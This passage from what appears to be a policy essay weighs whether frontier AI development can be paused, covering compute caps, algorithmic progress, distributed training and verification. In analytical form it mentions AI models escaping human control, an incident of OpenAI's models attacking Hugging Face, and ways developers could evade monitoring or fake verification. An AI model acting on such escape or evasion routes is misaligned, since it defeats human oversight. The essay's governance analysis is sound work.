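Some influential Chinese experts would accept narrower limits. In December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said "Development is paramount" and rejected a general slowdown. But he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants mandatory incident reporting and compares AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. The Global Times opinion article *What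 is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?* suggests cooperation on testing models for safety and fighting cybercrime. These statements don't commit the Chinese government, but they suggest that Beijing might consider a gate aimed at particular dangers.

### Incumbents write the rules

Many American opponents think the leading companies want limits in order to keep competitors out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that safety rules would burden newcomers and that an antitrust exemption would let established companies coordinate. Slowing down would also save these companies money, since they could spend less on training without fearing that a more ambitious rival would overtake them.

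The magazine compares the plan to one from the 1930s by Gerard Swope, president of General Electric. Swope wanted companies to form trade associations that would keep prices high, and his ideas helped shape the National Recovery Administration, which let American industries set common rules. The magazine also describes how railway companies lobbied for rules that made them publish their rates, which made it easy to see when one secretly undercut the others. Embedded evaluators could similarly show whether a company was training faster than it had agreed. But the railways' customers lost cheap transport, whereas the public might gain from knowing that a developer had broken a safety limit.

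Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chairman, has described the laboratories' safety campaign as a moat that would shut out competitors through compliance costs, according to a paraphrase in the newsletter AI Central. The newsletter makes a similar charge about the White House Accord, saying the six signatories already have the safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight that the accord asks for. If Congress turned the accord into law, the signatories would have little to change, while smaller companies would have to put all of these in place.

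Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of revenue from small developers than from large ones. Suppose audits, evaluators and security cost every developer $50 million a year, an invented figure. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 10 per cent.

Amodei's answer is to aim the rules at companies developing the most advanced systems instead of putting similar burdens on smaller businesses, as IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) reports. That would protect most small developers, but a newcomer about to catch up with Anthropic would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. Swope also exempted small firms, limiting his plan to companies with at least 50 employees. Lawmakers could reduce the cost to newcomers by funding the tests with a levy on revenue, so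 that the largest companies paid the most.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have a harder problem because they cannot recall a model or stop people from using it to build a successor during a waiting period. A law that required them to do so would in effect ban open-weight models at the frontier. This would remove some of the cheapest competition to Anthropic and OpenAI, and it could hurt people defending their own computers. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM, a Chinese open model, to analyse the attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked the work, according to The American Conservative.

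That case shows the value of a capable open model, but not that every future model would be safe to publish. Attackers can download the same model as defenders. A regulator could let vetted security teams use restricted models, although a small company might wait a long time for approval.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, finds Amodei sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. He doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. If they earned far less than the engineers they worked beside, many would apply for jobs at the company, and if they earned as much, the money would come from people with a stake in Anthropic's success. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years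 to act as an evaluator, which is the kind of relationship that worries him. His criticism supports a stronger gate that the companies do not control, since he wants the government to require supervision and fine companies that resist it.

The companies' motives are mixed at best. Sacks pointed out in September that a damaging cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to huge liability claims, so caution can also serve their financial interests. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the calls to a wish to maintain "market dominance". But Amodei asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller. Support for slowing down also goes well beyond the industry. In a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly. A company can profit from a rule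 that the public also needs, so it is better to judge a rule by whether its details protect people or the company than by the company's motives.

### The gatekeeper becomes too powerful

An agency that can stop an AI project can also use that power against companies or countries it dislikes. Carlsmith worries less about this happening within a country. The Federal Aviation Administration decides whether aircraft are safe but does not build or own any, and several manufacturers still compete. An AI regulator could work the same way.

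Governments have no similarly neutral body to judge rival states. Carlsmith fears that efforts to limit AI worldwide will instead lead to a single joint project, or to one country strong enough to force the others to comply. In either case, whoever controlled the most powerful AI would also have the right to forbid it elsewhere. A government in that position could stop its rivals for safety reasons and then decide that its own work was safe enough to continue.

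Citizens could also lose freedom. Officials would have to watch researchers and their computers closely to make sure nobody was secretly improving algorithms. Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed for high confidence "extremely scary", and much scarier than monitoring large data centres. A government could use the information it collected against political opponents or journalists.

An unrestrained race also concentrates power, as the MIRI researchers argue. Carlsmith accepts this and adds that a slower pace would give countries time to strengthen their institutions. He declines to say which danger is greater overall, and the answer probably differs between gates. A domestic waiting period gives officials little new power over ordinary people, but a worldwide ban on certain research would give them a great deal.

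### Progress jumps when the limit ends

A limit on training larger models may only postpone progress until the limit ends, when it would come all at once. Meanwhile, factories may keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. Critics call this unused stock of chips and methods an overhang.

If governments banned new frontier training runs for two years, developers could train with about 42 times as much effective compute when the ban ended, if both hardware and algorithms kept improving at their recent rates. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so after 24 months each chip would provide 2³ = 8 times as much effective compute. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has been doubling every 10 months, which would multiply that by about 5.3.

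| During the two-year ban | Gain from methods | Gain from chips | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue at recent rates | 8 times | 5.3 times | 42 times |
| Methods improve at half speed | 2.8 times | 5.3 times | 15 times |
| Methods at half speed, no new chips | 2.8 times | None | 2.8 times |
| Both stop | None | None | None |

Without the ban, developers would have gained the same factor of 42 over those two years, but in steps of about 2.5 times every six months, which would have given people time to notice each model's faults and adapt to it. The objection therefore holds only if chips or ideas keep piling up, the limit ends suddenly, developers can use the whole stock quickly, and the jump does more harm than the extra two years of safety research prevent.

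These premises often fail. Carlsmith expects progress in methods to slow during a pause if fewer people work on it and they have less compute for experiments. Companies may order fewer chips if they cannot use them for training, though they could still want them for running existing models. Less unused progress builds up under a compute cap than under a complete ban, because developers can use each better method in runs below the cap. Carlsmith also prefers rules that apply at every new level of capability to a single pause that ends when "the dam breaks". Officials could then let developers use the accumulated chips and methods gradually.

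Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining produces a small overhang, because the company is continuing smaller-scale research that Amodei admits will recover part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, six weeks of improvements in methods would reduce the compute needed for the next model by about 11 per cent. A delay of several years would be much harder to end safely.

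### What better design can fix

Limiting the gate to, for example, models that can conduct AI research or serious cyberattacks by themselves would answer much of the objection that it protects established companies from competition. It would also come closer to the limits Gao and Gong accept. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at the same December forum that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. A narrow rule could therefore miss the first dangerous model.

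Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight between independent bodies, and several governments could also share the keys to a hardware gate. Either measure would make abuse by one government harder but would also give more parties a chance to obstruct. Judicial review would help within a country. When the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June without giving details, a prompt hearing could have forced officials to show a judge their evidence. But no court has comparable authority over both the United States and China.

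Expiry dates would stop emergency powers from becoming permanent, but they could make an overhang worse because every developer would know when to have its chips ready. A law could reduce this problem by raising the technical limit in small steps and making the officials' powers expire unless lawmakers renewed them. Rivals might still prefer to wait for the powers to lapse.

Even a well-designed gate would delay AI's benefits. If safe superintelligence would cure diseases, people will die during any pause who might otherwise have lived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that, for people alive today, even a perfectly run slowdown is worthwhile for at most a few years. Carlsmith puts their average risk of death at 0.75 per cent a year, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 per cent. He calculates that, even if superintelligence would remove both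 risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of losing control of AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for the first few years, but perhaps not for decades.

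## Whether computing power still limits what a developer can build

Controls on hardware can keep developers from building a dangerous model only if building one takes a great deal of compute. Barnett splits this assumption into two conditions for a training cap: developers must need large, monitored clusters to train advanced models, and every model they can train below the cap must be harmless.

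Compute still matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers have increased the training compute of the largest models about fivefold each year. They would be unlikely to pay for that increase if they could get the same results without it. But better methods, training spread across sites, longer running times and copying could each let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, or with compute that a training cap does not count.

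### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. If a model needed 10^26 FLOP last year and an equally capable one needs 10^25 this year, progress was tenfold. The name is slightly misleading, because much of the gain may come from better training data.

Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3 to 60 times a year. The lowest comes from Ho and colleagues, who estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. Carlsmith uses this figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of capability and estimates progress in two ways. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, looks for the model trained with the least computing power at each level of an index of ten tests. Epoch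 AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all of these estimates and adds its author's guess.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
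| Scher, overall judgement | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

Amodei guessed about 4 times a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Ho and colleagues and Scher disagree partly because they counted different things. Ho and colleagues studied only pretraining, in models from 2012 to 2023. Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from later training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. He also measured catch-up, meaning how soon someone can match an existing model with less compute. Catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know the goal is reachable and can train on the outputs of the model they are trying to match.

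The data are also thin. For each capability level, Scher draws a line through the models that used the least compute, often only five or six of them. The compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of 57 on an average that he weighted by his own judgement. Individual levels range from a factor of 2 a year to about 30,000. The steepest line begins with Grok 3, an xAI model that used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released a model of similar ability that had apparently used far less, but the difference did not come from methods invented during that week. When a critic objected to such outliers, Scher removed Grok 3 and one other model. The average fell to 44, and the median stayed at 16.

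Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of performance can fall. Qwen3-30B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall roughly 40-fold in a year. However, Qwen3-30B reasons at length before it answers, so it takes more compute to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

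The essay from Epoch AI estimates, with little confidence, that efficiency grows 10 times a year, but it also gives reasons to doubt the high figures. One critic has argued that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of an estimate the essay's author had helped produce. And if efficiency had grown 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different.

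### How long a cap would last

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the cap is 10^24, as in MIRI's draft treaty. The requirement has to fall a hundredfold to get under the cap. If it falls r times a year, this takes

log 100 ÷ log r years.

If the computation required fell another tenfold, to 10^23 operations, a developer could reach the capability in six months with 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unregistered.

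| Fall in compute per year | Years until 10^24 is enough | Years until 10^23 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 times | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A fixed cap would therefore last between one and four years. Officials could keep lowering it, but if they had to cut it tenfold each year, it would reach 10^22 within four years, the level below which the draft requires no approval. They would then be regulating much ordinary research.

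The starting figure matters as much as the rate. If the capability takes 10^28 FLOP today, all the times in the middle column double. Nobody knows which figure is right, which is why Scher and colleagues set their ceiling so low.

The fastest rates probably don't apply to a capability that nobody has reached. If a cap takes effect before anyone builds a dangerous model, developers have no such model to copy and no proof that it is possible. The rate of progress at the frontier is then a better guide, and it is probably slower than the rate of catch-up. The fastest rates are more appropriate for a capability that some company already has.

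### Whether limits would slow progress too

A cap would also slow progress in the methods if researchers need large training runs to improve them. The best evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tries to explain the estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues replaced the improvements in a small modern model with older techniques and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. Others they found in published research accounted for another factor of less than 10, leaving most of the 22,000 unexplained.

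Much of the rest seems to come from improvements that help more as models grow. The transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of the LSTM, the design it replaced, to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better level. When Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the size models had reached in 2023, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88 per cent of the progress they could explain, on a logarithmic scale.

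If this pattern holds, part of the apparently steady flow of new ideas comes from spending more on compute, so a cap on compute would slow that flow too. A cap would also make it harder for researchers to test ideas for large models. The Epoch AI essay cites a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 and found that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

But according to the essay, none of the experiments used more than about 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about 2023 rest on extending the trends by a factor of 100,000. The experiments also left out later stages of training and did not test better data. A developer can improve data without a large training run, so chip limits may do less to slow this progress. Most of the known gains would also already appear in training runs well below 10^24 FLOP.

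A cap would stop the growth in compute, which would slow progress even if methods kept improving at full speed. Compute now grows fivefold a year and methods improve sixfold, for a combined 30-fold gain. Under a cap, only the sixfold gain would remain, so progress that now takes a year would take about 1.9 years. If methods improve 60-fold a year instead, it would take only about 1.4 years.

Restricting research could slow improvements in the methods. If their efficiency took twice as long to double, every figure in the table above would double. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

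### Training spread over many sites

Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips must exchange results constantly. With newer methods, each site can train its own copy for a while and then share a compressed summary of the changes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that train models together over the internet.

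Large companies' training runs would still be easy to find if they were spread across many sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a training run across a dozen sites that together draw 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Inspectors would have to add up the computing done at all the sites, but each site would be an enormous building with its own power supply.

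Community projects are much smaller. The largest as of March 2026 was a model that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained with at least 70 participants, up to 20 of them at a time. It has 72 billion weights and learned from 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the run used about

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP,

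nearly half of MIRI's ceiling. The participants' chips trained for 20 minutes at a time and then waited about 70 seconds to exchange results, so they were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. An earlier project, INTELLECT-1, managed 82 per cent with a model a seventh of the size.

The engineering was more impressive than the resulting model, which Lidin and colleagues found about level with Llama 2 70B. Meta released Llama 2 70B in 2023 and used a little under twice as much compute to train it. If methods had become three times as efficient each year, matching it in 2026 should have taken about a twentieth of its compute. The team was trying to show that open participation could work rather than to minimize compute, but the comparison does suggest that better methods don't reach every developer automatically.

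Splitting a training run across many sites also wastes compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that dividing training among eight sites has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute. It estimates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same performance. When the paper appeared, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs. Their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

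Epoch AI doubts that community projects can find enough chips to catch up with frontier developers this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have completed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is less than today's frontier training runs use, but 20 times MIRI's ceiling.

A government or rich company that wanted to hide a training run could scatter the chips without recruiting volunteers. MIRI's draft already counts chips that work together on a task as one cluster, so scattering them would make the run harder to notice but not legal. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that a determined developer could exploit a gap in current and proposed thresholds, though the cost rises steeply with the size of the run. It recommends limiting the memory of small clusters as well as their speed. Since chips must hold a model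 in memory to train it, this would make evasion much more expensive without ruling it out.

The strongest sceptical position is that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would require controlling all distributed computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes this seriously and warns that frontier training could become undetectable within a decade. That is possible if training across scattered sites keeps improving, but a decade is much longer than most of the times in the table above. Better methods would probably make a fixed cap ineffective before training became undetectable.

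### Running a model for longer

A training cap limits the operations used to build a model, but developers can also improve its answers by letting it run longer on each question. Reasoning models do this by writing out intermediate steps, checking them and trying again.

Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token it writes. A model with 100 billion weights uses about 10^14 FLOP for a 500-token answer. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens first, it uses about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, or 200 times as much. This compute doesn't count towards the training cap, and the owner can use that much again on every question. The Epoch AI essay on algorithmic progress cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute.

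It can also be hard to separate training a model from running it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and then learns from the best ones. When the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 over the internet, making the attempts used four times as much compute as learning from them. A law on training compute would have to explicitly include both.

Barnett sees one reason for optimism, which is that a model that becomes dangerous only when it runs for an enormous number of hours may need a large cluster that inspectors already monitor. Aguirre's proposed limit on running models would apply there. But *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that many small deployments could together use as much compute as one large one, without any of them being big enough to attract attention. Thousands of separate copies could search for software flaws this way, but a single long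 chain of reasoning is harder to divide.

### Copying a stronger model

Distillation lets a developer train a model with less computing power by using somebody else's model as a teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute.

That figure counts only the smaller model's training, because the teacher already existed. Distillation also does little to advance the frontier, because it mainly passes on what the teacher can already do. A compute cap that prevented anyone from building a dangerous model would therefore also prevent anyone from distilling one, but a cap imposed after such a model existed would be much weaker, because followers could catch up using a fraction of the original compute.

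Released weights make copying even easier, because the developer cannot recall them. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, so the six- or seven-month gap between American and Chinese models is a rough estimate of how long a new capability stays private. The estimate is rough because some Chinese models are closed, and test scores may overstate the abilities of models that developers trained with the tests in mind.

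This lag limits what export controls and company-level pauses can do. If an American company trained a model that could do AI research by itself, governments might have about half a year to respond before a similar model was free to download. Restricting access to the American model would slow distillation but would not stop other developers from finding the same methods.

### When AI does the research

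All these trends could speed up if AI systems take over the research. METR thinks AI help has already nearly doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress. If AI help made everyone's methods improve twice as fast, the times in the table on caps would halve.

Whether the speed-up would keep accelerating depends on how much extra research improves the efficiency of AI methods. Economists measure this with a number, r, defined so that doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2. If r is above 1, each improvement lets AI do enough additional research to make the next one come sooner, but if r is below 1, the process slows down. The Epoch AI essay reports estimates both above and below 1.

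Its author thinks that many of these estimates assumed too little past progress, which would make r too low. But they also ignored the possibility that past progress came from larger training runs, which would make r too high. He leans against expecting a runaway acceleration, because a shortage of compute would probably hold the research back, but he gives about a 15 per cent chance that methods will improve 100,000-fold in a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP would fall below a cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than five months.

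Hardware would respond more slowly because, although AI could help engineers design better chips, somebody would still have to build and equip the factories. Faster chips don't directly weaken a cap on total FLOP, but they make it easier to reach the cap with a small, cheap machine. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

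### Which losses governments could undo

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could reverse each one:

| Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Developers get round chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips | Methods keep improving |
| AI companies gain too much political influence | Chip production spreads to too many places | New approaches or longer running times replace training compute |
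| States refuse international verification | Scattered training becomes practical | Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model |
| States do not deter or punish violations | Limits on research fail | Somebody releases its weights |
| | Society comes to depend on AI | A model escapes and survives without human help |
| | War or new AI powers make agreement harder | |

These are one researcher's judgements, but the pattern makes sense. A government can reverse its decision about inspections, but nobody can take back a method once it is published. Hardware falls in between because officials could recover hidden chips with enough effort.

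The table is also useful for deciding what to do first. Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated and developing ways to monitor their use, all of which cost relatively little today. These steps keep a future cap possible, but they don't address the improvement in methods, which he considers almost impossible to reverse. To address that improvement, governments would need to limit research, and such limits are among the least popular parts of MIRI's treaty.

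### What would settle the dispute

A forecast Scher made in late 2025 can be used to partly test these estimates. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored about 66 on the index he uses after roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the critic who had questioned his method predicted 3 × 10^23. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, the figure would be about 1.3 × 10^24. The date has passed, so somebody could now score recent models on the 2025 version of the index. A result near either prediction would be strong evidence against the slow estimates, but it would not show how much of the gain came from distillation.

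A compute cap would have failed if a developer used less than 10^24 FLOP to train a model that matched a dangerous frontier model, without training on that model's outputs. A frontier-scale training run spread across many sites would be equally strong evidence against the claim that developers need large clusters. So far, public training runs over the internet have been far below that scale.

Sceptics should accept that compute still limits progress if Gundlach and colleagues' results hold up in much larger experiments, or if researchers with few chips fall steadily behind equally skilled ones with many. Both sides can cite Chinese companies as evidence, because these companies have far less compute and remain only six or seven months behind, but they also distil American models and rent chips abroad. We would learn more from a year in which American companies effectively blocked distillation.

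Barnett argues that governments should act before these results are in, because nobody can currently identify the point after which restraint becomes impossible. That is a good argument for inexpensive steps such as tracking chips, but a weaker one for a worldwide cap, which would impose burdens immediately and, on the estimates above, could remain useful for anywhere from one year to more than four.

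## Whether each side can see that the other complies

If the United States and China agreed on a compute cap, each would want to verify that the other was complying, because a government that held back while its rival cheated would get the worst payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. Each would have to establish where the other's chips are, what they are being used for, whether secret sites exist, and what researchers are working on.

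Three long reports examine how hostile governments could verify each other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written for MIRI, surveys the methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, combines them into six largely separate systems. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), an Oxford-led report, compares the kinds of agreement that governments might want to verify. All three groups think strong verification is achievable but say that much of the technology still needs years of work. The reports share some authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate findings would be.

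| What to establish | Main methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where declared chips are | Registers, inspectors, cameras, location signals | Governments may refuse access to military sites |
| What those chips are doing | Sensors, repeated calculations, tests in a shared data centre | Most of the technology is unfinished |
| Whether secret sites exist | Tracking chips from the factory, satellites, spies, whistleblowers | Chips already sold are hard to trace |
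| What researchers work on | Interviews, whistleblowers, tracking key staff | Some projects need few people and little equipment |

A cheat will choose the easiest route, so strong checks in some rows may not make up for a gap in another. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a system by its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false reports about known data centres but only 30 per cent of secret data centres, a careful cheat would build a secret one and face a 30 per cent risk of being caught.

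### Proof of compliance can expose secrets

Governments often refuse the inspections that would make an agreement credible. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. An inspector who searches a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, the two sides cannot make a deal.

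How much openness they need depends on how quickly a cheat could succeed. In a simplified version of their model, which leaves out the cost of arming and the lower value of future gains, cheating does not pay if

(s + d(1 − s)) × V ≥ s × G.

Here s is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that monitors detect it. V is how much better off the state is under the deal than under punishment, and G is how much better off it would be with the new weapon. Suppose V is 10 and G is 40. If s is 10 per cent, monitors must have at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the programme each period. If s is 20 per cent, they need a three-in-four chance.

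Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman think the resulting doubt contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses.

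On this theory, AI should be hard to monitor. Monitoring has to be more intrusive when a weapon resembles civilian equipment, and it is more dangerous when the same site holds other secrets. The chips that train a dangerous model also run ordinary business software, and their data centre may hold model weights, customers' data and military work. Harack and colleagues advise governments to start keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment now, so that they could admit inspectors later.

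### Counting warheads under a cover

The United States and Russia managed the problem under the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons by restricting what inspectors could see. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, each country gave every one of its missiles and bombers an identification number and told the other where they were. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year at short notice. Inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile, but the host could cover them to hide their design.

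MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's survey suggests a similar arrangement for data centres. Inspectors would count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart would have owners declare their chips in advance, so that inspectors could check a random sample against the register. Baker and colleagues would have the host's staff escort inspectors everywhere, as in nuclear arms control. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although an attacker could have used the information. MIRI's draft treaty allows 20 inspections of suspected sites a year, close to the number allowed under New START.

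START is a less useful precedent for verifying how chips are used. New START limited the number of warheads, and inspectors could count them without removing their covers. A compute cap limits how people use their chips, and a chip used for training looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

START-style inspections also need both governments to keep cooperating. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020. They had not resumed by 2023, when Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes arms control as already precarious before the invasion.

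### Checking a calculation without reading it

Inspectors could use features built into a country's chips to see how it uses them. Some leading chips have a feature called confidential computing, which runs approved software on protected data and signs the result. An inspector could use it to test an AI model without seeing the weights. Harack and colleagues think this approach could start quickly because the hardware already exists.

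Baker and colleagues doubt that today's confidential computing is secure enough. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. A state would have far more money and could take its own chips apart. If the flaws were in the hardware, owners might have to replace it, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart also think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states, so confidential computing looks more useful for early trials than as a treaty's main safeguard.

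Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them for security and add them to chips already in use. One kind records samples of the data passing between chips, as some versions of FlexHEG would. Another measures power use, which indicates how hard the chips are working. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and deploy such devices in as little as several months of focused effort. That seems optimistic for a whole country. Baker and colleagues note that precise monitoring might need a device for every chip, or millions in total, and that the most thorough recorders would require changes to proprietary network equipment.

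Whichever hardware collects the evidence, somebody has to examine it without stealing it. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together:

1. While a job runs, the monitoring hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code that can later prove whether data are the original without revealing them.
2. The developer sends the code, data and weights to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
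3. Computers there confirm that everything matches the commitment, then run tests that the developer cannot see.
4. Only the results leave the building.

The neutral data centre would do for a calculation what the cover did for a warhead. It could also repeat random parts of a training run to see whether they give the reported result. If 1 per cent of the reported steps were false and the computers repeated 300 of them, the chance of finding at least one false step would be

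1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent.

That assumes repeating a step always exposes a false one. But honest runs can produce slightly different results, and Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might fake results that pass a simple comparison. They list developing better tests among the unsolved research problems.

Scher and Thiergart favour limiting connection speeds, a cruder method that needs no access to the code and that MIRI's draft treaty also suggests. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Each group would have fast internal links, but its outside connection would be only fast enough to carry text. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

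### Looking for secret sites

A country could declare some of its chips honestly and hide the rest. Satellites and electricity records may reveal a very large data centre, but a smaller one is hard to distinguish from one used for ordinary computing. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings may be effective if governments need to find only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. To find smaller sites, governments would instead track the chips, which come from fewer than 20 advanced factories.

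People are the other main source of evidence, because a secret data centre needs builders, suppliers and technicians. Intelligence agencies can look for such people without the host's consent. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and an international inspectorate for AI would probably depend on them too, since it would have no spies of its own. Governments might trust an international inspectorate more than a rival's inspectors not to steal secrets, but it would take longer to set up. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

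### How fast inspectors must be

Breakout time is how long a party that breaks an agreement needs to gain a decisive advantage. For a secret training run, most of it may be the time the chips take. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, 10,000 hidden H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 10,000) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.

Better methods shorten this:

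| Hidden H100s | 10^26 FLOP today | Methods 3 times as efficient | Methods 10 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 2.6 years | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 96 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 1 day | 7 hours |

Yearly inspections could miss a run on 10,000 chips. With 100,000 chips, even monthly inspections might come too late, because governments also need time to respond. MIRI's draft treaty gives a suspected country five days to explain itself and another day to admit inspectors. That leaves about three weeks to notice a 29-day run, and less if the Council takes time to order the inspection. The other side would have longer to react while the developer refined the model and put it to use, but by then somebody could have copied the model.

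The same arithmetic shows how precise the sensors must be. If a country declares a million H100s and inspectors can estimate their total work to within 5 per cent, the error could hide the work of 50,000 chips, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. The same percentage error hides more computing as the country's stock of chips grows. Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors suit agreements in which a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm.

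A government could also expel the inspectors and train openly on its declared chips, which would take only three days with a million chips. Its rivals would find out through verification, but this would not slow the training. To slow it, the agreement would have to reduce the number of working chips in advance or let other parties disable them.

### What several checks add together

Because every method has flaws, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, recorders on the network, and sensors that measure power use and similar signs. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. In principle, each layer could check compliance with a whole agreement.

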